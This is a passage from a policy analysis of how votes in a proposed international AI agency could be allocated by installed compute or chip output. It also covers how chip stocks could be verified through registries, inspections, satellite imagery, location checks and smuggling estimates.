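Either measure alone would let one member decide everything. Even with the coffee council's ceiling, which keeps each member below two-thirds of the votes, the United States or Taiwan would have a comfortable majority. Combining the measures avoids this mainly because each gives the most votes to a different member. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, neither the United States nor Taiwan could block it alone, though Taiwan would be only 20 votes short.

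Equal votes also matter more than compute for almost every other member. The eleven other members get 220 of their 235 votes from the equal share. The European Union would gain far more votes if its 27 states joined separately than if it built data centres. With separate membership, each member's equal share would fall to 8.7 votes, but the 27 would together have about 250, more than the United States with 225.

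No formula can settle whether Taiwan should have its own votes. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has no seat in the United Nations. The World Trade Organization admitted it as a separate customs territory, and an AI agency could do the same. If the agency instead accepted Beijing's claim and credited Taiwan's chips to China, China would have about 354 votes under the mix, enough to block decisions alone. It would have all 1,000 if only output counted.

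Changing who gets the credit can affect the votes more than changing the weights. The next table keeps the 400/300/300 mix. Its owner rule gives the United States 83% of installed compute, the middle of the possible range, and China 5%, and reduces the other members' shares in proportion. Its component rule weights processors, packaging and memory equally, and assumes that South Korean companies supply 75% of the memory, American companies 22% and Chinese companies 3%.

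| Credit for the stock | Credit for the flow | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Place of fabrication | 236 | 59 | 314 | 26 |
| Host | Component suppliers | 258 | 59 | 217 | 101 |
| Host | Designer's home | 527 | 59 | 23 | 26 |
| Owner's home | Place of fabrication | 269 | 44 | 313 | 24 |
| Owner's home | Designer's home | 560 | 44 | 22 | 24 |

Crediting installed compute to the owner's country rather than the host country adds 33 votes to the American total. Crediting chip output to the country of design rather than fabrication adds 291 and gives the United States a majority by itself. Even if negotiators agreed to count stock and flow equally, nearly all of the dispute would therefore remain. The United States would probably argue for design, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for components. The choice among these three matters little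 to China's own total, but China has strong reason to prevent an American majority.

### A stock that is mostly one year's output

In the timber agreements, forests and exports measure different things, because a country can keep a forest for centuries without selling any of it. Few AI chips stay unused for long, and the industry is growing so fast that recent output makes up most of the stock. If output grows 2.5 times a year, the last three years account for 94% of all the chips ever made. A three-year average of output, like the one the timber formula uses for exports, would be close to a third of the stock. Worldwide, the two measures would therefore cover almost the same chips. They distribute votes differently because output is counted where manufacturers make the chips, and installed compute is counted where data centres run them.

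The share of the stock that is less than a year old follows from two numbers, the factor *g* by which the stock grows in a year and the fraction *d* of the old stock that retires:

share installed in the last year = 1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ *g*

Suppose a country begins the year with 100 chips, retires 10 and ends with 250. Ninety of the old chips remain, so 160 of the 250, or 64%, are new.

Epoch AI's totals include retired chips. If its figures show growth of 2.6 times and a tenth of the old stock has retired, the stock still in service has grown 2.5 times, as in the example. Each growth estimate in the table includes the same adjustment. The average since 2022 comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

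| Growth in a year, before retirements | Share under a year old, none retired | Share under a year old, a tenth retired |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times (mid-2025 to mid-2026) | 62% | 64% |
| 3 times (2025) | 67% | 69% |
| 3.3 times (yearly average since 2022) | 70% | 72% |
| 4.6 times (agent index, mid-2025 to mid-2026) | 78% | 80% |

Retirements hardly affect the result, so it matters little that the lifetime of AI hardware is disputed, as Epoch AI notes. Growth affects it much more, and growth in new capacity has slowed since a surge in 2023. If the stock eventually grew by only 20% a year and a tenth of it retired each year, a quarter would be under a year old. Installed compute would then behave more like the other stocks that councils have counted.

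Forest area changes far more slowly than the stock of chips. A loss of 1% a year would be rapid for a large tropical country, and it would reduce Brazil's timber votes by about one. A timber council can therefore use a survey several years old without misplacing many votes, but an AI agency that used a year-old count would miss most of the chips.

The more members' growth rates differ, the less accurately a fixed vote table would reflect their shares of the total stock. Suppose two members start with one unit each, and one doubles its stock every year while the other triples it. After two years they have 4 and 9 units, or 31% and 69% of the total, but a two-year vote table drawn up at the start would still give them 500 votes each.

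A three-year average would make this worse. Averaging the stocks at the start, after one year and after two gives the slower member 35% and the faster one 65%, although their current shares are 31% and 69%. If the agency used that average for another two years, the slower member would still have 350 votes even after its share of the stock had fallen to 16%.

Actual growth rates are closer together, so the errors would be smaller. The American shares of new compute and the growth in output together suggest that the United States hosted about 69% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If it kept receiving 78% of new compute and output kept growing 2.5 times a year, its share would be about 74% at the end of 2026 and 77% a year later. A two-year table based on the figures for the end of 2025 would then be about 80 votes out of date when it expired. Only 22 of the 1,000 producer votes moved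 between the last two timber tables.

A three-year average would lower the American starting figure by another two percentage points. Unlike coffee exports, compute has so far only risen, so an average would mainly base the votes on older data. An agency could avoid most of the error by drawing up a new table every year from the latest quarter's figures, although the United States would still gain roughly 60 votes between the first table and the second.

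## What each AI measure would reward and how it could be checked

An AI agency might want to slow the growth of computing power, but a formula based on installed compute would give the United States more votes each year as it added more. The timber council avoids this conflict because it gives votes for forests, which it wants its members to keep. Governments choosing a measure for AI would have to consider what it encourages and whether anyone could check the figures.

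### The case for installed compute

Developers need chips to train and run AI models, so installed compute is a fairly direct measure of where AI work can happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments often have to locate chips before they can verify anything else about them, such as whether a developer is using them for a prohibited training run.

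Installed compute is also a rough measure of potential harm, as reactor capacity is in the nuclear convention. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. A country could therefore become more dangerous without adding chips. If the new methods spread to every member, this is a bigger problem for a fixed limit on compute than for votes, because votes depend on each member's share of the total.

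The countries that host the chips would also bear most of the inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which inspectors have continuing access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras monitor them, and operators switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. A government that accepts this on its territory has a fair claim to a say in the rules, much as wheat exporters had one based on the sales they guaranteed. Because inspectors visit the data centre, this argument favours crediting chips to the country where it is located rather than to the owner's country.

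### The case for chip output

Chip output is easier to count because so few factories are involved. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 make cutting-edge AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, other stages are even more concentrated. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre.

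The same concentration lets producers restrict supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production if tracking failed, because nobody could yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. An agency trying to slow the growth of compute would need only a handful of governments to cooperate, which is a good reason to give those governments votes.

However, the US government shares this power with the governments that host the factories, because it decides which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 US licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling the most advanced model the rule allowed. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Congress is also considering the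 Match Act, which would force US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

### What an extra vote would cost

Allocating votes by installed compute would reward countries for building data centres, and allocating them by chip output would reward countries for making chips. An agency might want less of both, and two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production.

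Output votes would hardly discourage the dominant producer from cutting back, but they would reward a smaller rival for expanding. Suppose Taiwan makes 97% of the chips and China makes 3%. If Taiwan halves its output while China's stays level, Taiwan's share falls only to 94%. If China triples its output while Taiwan's stays level, China's share rises to 8.5%, a gain of about 16 votes under the 400/300/300 mix.

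Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Google data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $9.0 billion, which gives a rough price of $45,000 per H100-equivalent. With a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, a country with none would need about 134,000 to gain one vote under the mix, at a cost of $6 billion. The United States would need about 480,000, at a cost of almost $22 billion, because it already has most of the stock and its own additions enlarge the total. Even if all 1,000 votes followed installed compute, a vote would cost a newcomer $1.8 billion, compared with about $3,280 a year in dues for a timber vote.

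Keeping votes would also be expensive. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, at a total cost of $15.0 billion. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year until then, the enlarged site will be worth about 1.5 votes, roughly what the present site is worth if the world's stock is now 40 million H100-equivalents.

No government would spend such sums for votes alone, and most of the spending is by companies, which would not vote. The votes might slightly influence government decisions, such as whether to subsidise a data centre. Because a newcomer gets more votes per chip than the United States does, that influence would favour spreading compute across more countries. Scher and Thiergart would prefer fewer governments to have the chips, since that makes an agreement easier to verify.

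The incentive would be much stronger if votes carried quotas. Governments would have good reason to build early if the agency allocated permitted compute according to past holdings, as oil producers do under the OPEC+ capacity assessment. A member close to a veto might also value a few extra votes highly. Taiwan would be about 20 votes short of a veto under the mix, and building enough data centres to gain them would cost more than $120 billion. It would do better to argue over who gets credit for a chip, since that choice can move nearly 300 votes.

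### Limiting the reward for building

Governments could cap the votes of any one member, as the coffee council does. The United States would have 236 votes under the mix, so with a ceiling of 200 it would gain no votes by building another data centre. Members below the ceiling would still gain votes by building, and they might include the countries whose data centres most concerned the agency.

Freezing the figures at a base year would remove the reward for later building. To prevent a rush to build before the deadline, governments could choose a year that had already passed. But at the present rate of growth, the chips counted in the base year would make up only about 6% of the stock three years later. Countries that had expanded since would demand a new base year, and if they expected to get one, they would again have a reason to build.

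The agency could instead give credit only for chips that a government had declared and inspectors had checked. This would still reward building, but only if the government disclosed it. A government that hid a million H100-equivalents would lose about 7.5 votes under the mix, with a stock of 40 million. That loss is small, so the rule would probably not sway a government determined to hide a military project. It might persuade governments with less to hide to file complete declarations.

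Dues that rise with votes would do little to discourage building. If an agency divided an illustrative budget of $1 billion a year by votes, each vote would cost $1 million a year in dues, while the chips behind it would cost $6 billion. An annual levy of 5% on the cost of the chips would be large enough to matter, at about $300 million a vote. But at the Omaha price, the United States would owe roughly $65 billion a year, and it would hardly join on those terms.

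An agreement could also copy the nuclear convention and use installed compute to set what members owe, while basing votes on something else. Governments would then have a reason to declare too few chips instead of too many, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips.

### Factory records

Most research on verifying AI agreements assumes states will hide chips to evade a limit. A vote formula would also tempt them to overstate how many they have, which is easier to catch because an inspector can visit a declared site and count the chips.

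For now, outsiders estimate output from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products, $102.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025, and uses chip prices to convert that into a number of chips. Nvidia does not consistently report sales by chip model, so Epoch AI relies partly on the company's comments to investors to divide the total among models.

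Factory records could replace these estimates with a count by serial number, but the agency would also need to know each chip's model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share of the chips were more powerful models.

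A chipmaker's purchases of parts provide a second check. If it reported too few processors, it would appear to have bought more memory and packaging than it needed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar test, which compares the parts implied by Epoch's chip sales estimates with industry estimates of supply.

Factory records would be enough to check votes based on chip output, once governments had agreed who gets credit for that output. For votes based on installed compute, the records supply only a worldwide total of new chips, because they do not show where the chips go or when owners scrap them.

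### Registries and inspections

A registry would fill part of that gap. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, data-centre operators would register each chip they own and its location, and report any sale. Inspectors would then confirm that a random sample of the registered chips is there, and cameras would record any chips being removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry within a year, although getting inspectors access would be politically difficult.

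Random samples are good at exposing large exaggerations. If 5% of the chips in a registry did not exist, an inspector who looked for 100 randomly chosen chips would have only a 0.6% chance of finding them all. If 1% did not exist, the chance would be 37%. Inspectors would need larger samples to catch small errors, and would have to prevent owners from moving the same chips between sites.

The chips already in use are harder to register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, or 15 votes under the mix if one country had them all.

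Aarne and Petrie (2025) are also fairly optimistic in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect a census based on chipmakers' records to cover nearly all chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. Their main concern is that governments could press companies to falsify the records. If chips earned votes, a government might also want companies to keep scrapped chips on their books.

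Such records revealed a discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The comparison did not show where the remaining processors, roughly 50,000, had gone.

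### Satellite images and electricity

Satellite images can confirm that a declared data centre exists. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) uses them to check members' declarations without entering the sites. The best clue is the cooling equipment, which is harder to recognise at smaller sites. The descriptions in the table are from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the votes are calculated assuming the 400/300/300 mix and a world stock of 40 million.

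| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 0.00075 |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The draft treaty would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, and a cluster near that threshold is far too small to find this way. Missing such small sites would hardly affect votes, because even 10,000 H100-equivalents would earn less than a tenth of a vote.

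The 10-megawatt limit will also hide more computing power as chips become more efficient. Google's Omaha site now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 implies about 2,300 per megawatt, so a 10-megawatt site could then hold about 23,000.

Images are less useful for measuring how much compute a site contains. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Such estimates would expose a government that declared a data centre where none existed, but could easily miss an exaggeration of 30%. Coverage is also limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used images, permits and other public sources to track 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

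Electricity records have a similar weakness, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. A meter is more useful at a declared site, where inspectors can compare the site's power use with what its listed chips should need.

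### Location checks and US law

Chips could also help confirm their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Slow networks can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers narrows down where the chip could be.

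The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies a chip, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand such an attack by a capable state, and expected safer designs to take at least two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that, until research advances, states will probably be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

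Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Because of the "or", companies might be able to meet the requirement with better records instead of location checks.

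An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But according to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November that smaller specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, a program that shows where processors are so that the US government can audit them.

The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill was awaiting a House vote at the time of the report.

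Even if the defence bill passes, it would not give an international agency most of the data for its count. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's compute is, and chips that Huawei makes in China. American companies and the US government would own the tracking data and would have to agree to share it.

### Smuggled chips

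Epoch AI estimates smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, have left legitimate supply chains. These total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from a single case in which US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then discounts doubtful allegations and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the market inside China by the number of chips each one handles.

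| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
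| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates share some of their evidence, so their overlap supports them less than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk started with the figure for 2024 from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's resale method also draws on CNAS. One of CNAS's sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. CNAS (2025) called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

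The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It bases the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), which searched six months of government records for diverted chips, says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

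Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock. That would add 9 votes under the mix, and the range of the estimate would add 4 to 22. China would have to declare the chips to receive those votes. Selling them is legal in China, but their serial numbers could identify the original buyers and expose the smugglers' suppliers to prosecution elsewhere. Members would also have to decide whether smuggled chips should count. Counting them would reward evasion of US law, but bringing them under inspection might justify the extra votes.

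### Rented, idle and obsolete chips

Renting would complicate the count if votes went to the users' countries, but not if they went to host countries, because the chips stay in place when the customers change. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). An inspector would have found every chip in place, and only the cloud companies' customer records could have shown who was using them. Renting could affect a large part of the stock. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent.

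Idle chips should probably count if votes are meant to reflect potential harm, because their owners can switch them on at short notice. The nuclear convention counts idle reactors for a similar reason. But a government could then earn votes for broken hardware, so inspectors would need to see the chips run.

Obsolete chips would matter less while the stock is growing quickly. Counting in H100-equivalents already gives them less weight. Epoch AI, for example, counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100s as 126 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, so after five years a new chip does about ten times as much with the same electricity. Owners will therefore usually replace old chips. If growth slowed, a government might find it worthwhile to buy discarded chips cheaply and keep them running for votes. The agency could prevent this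 by removing chips from the count after a fixed number of years, but some of those chips could still do dangerous work.

### Votes for the states under inspection

Under either measure, the states that the agency most needs to restrain would have the most votes. If only one measure counted, the United States or Taiwan alone would have a majority, and could refuse inspections at home and order intrusive ones abroad. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

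Defenders of these measures can reply that an agency would have little effect without the consent of such states. The International Court of Justice gave much the same reason for reserving most of the maritime safety seats for countries with large fleets. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs "some participation from monitored countries". Inspectors cannot enter a data centre if the host government refuses, and nobody can halt chip production without the cooperation of the governments that control the factories and their equipment. Satellites can observe a data centre without the host's permission, but they cannot count the chips inside.

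This reply justifies giving those states enough votes to protect their interests, but not a majority. The commodity agreements do this by requiring separate majorities of producers and consumers. An AI agency could put the states with most of the chips or factories on one side and all other states on the other. It would then use installed compute or chip output only to divide the first side's votes. It would still need to limit any one state's share of those votes, because otherwise the United States or Taiwan could control that side alone.

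The objection would still have some force, since a state that opposes new limits only needs to block them, and its companies can keep building in the meantime. But that state could refuse to join under any formula. Governments could reduce the problem by writing the main inspection duties into the treaty, so that inspections could begin without another vote.
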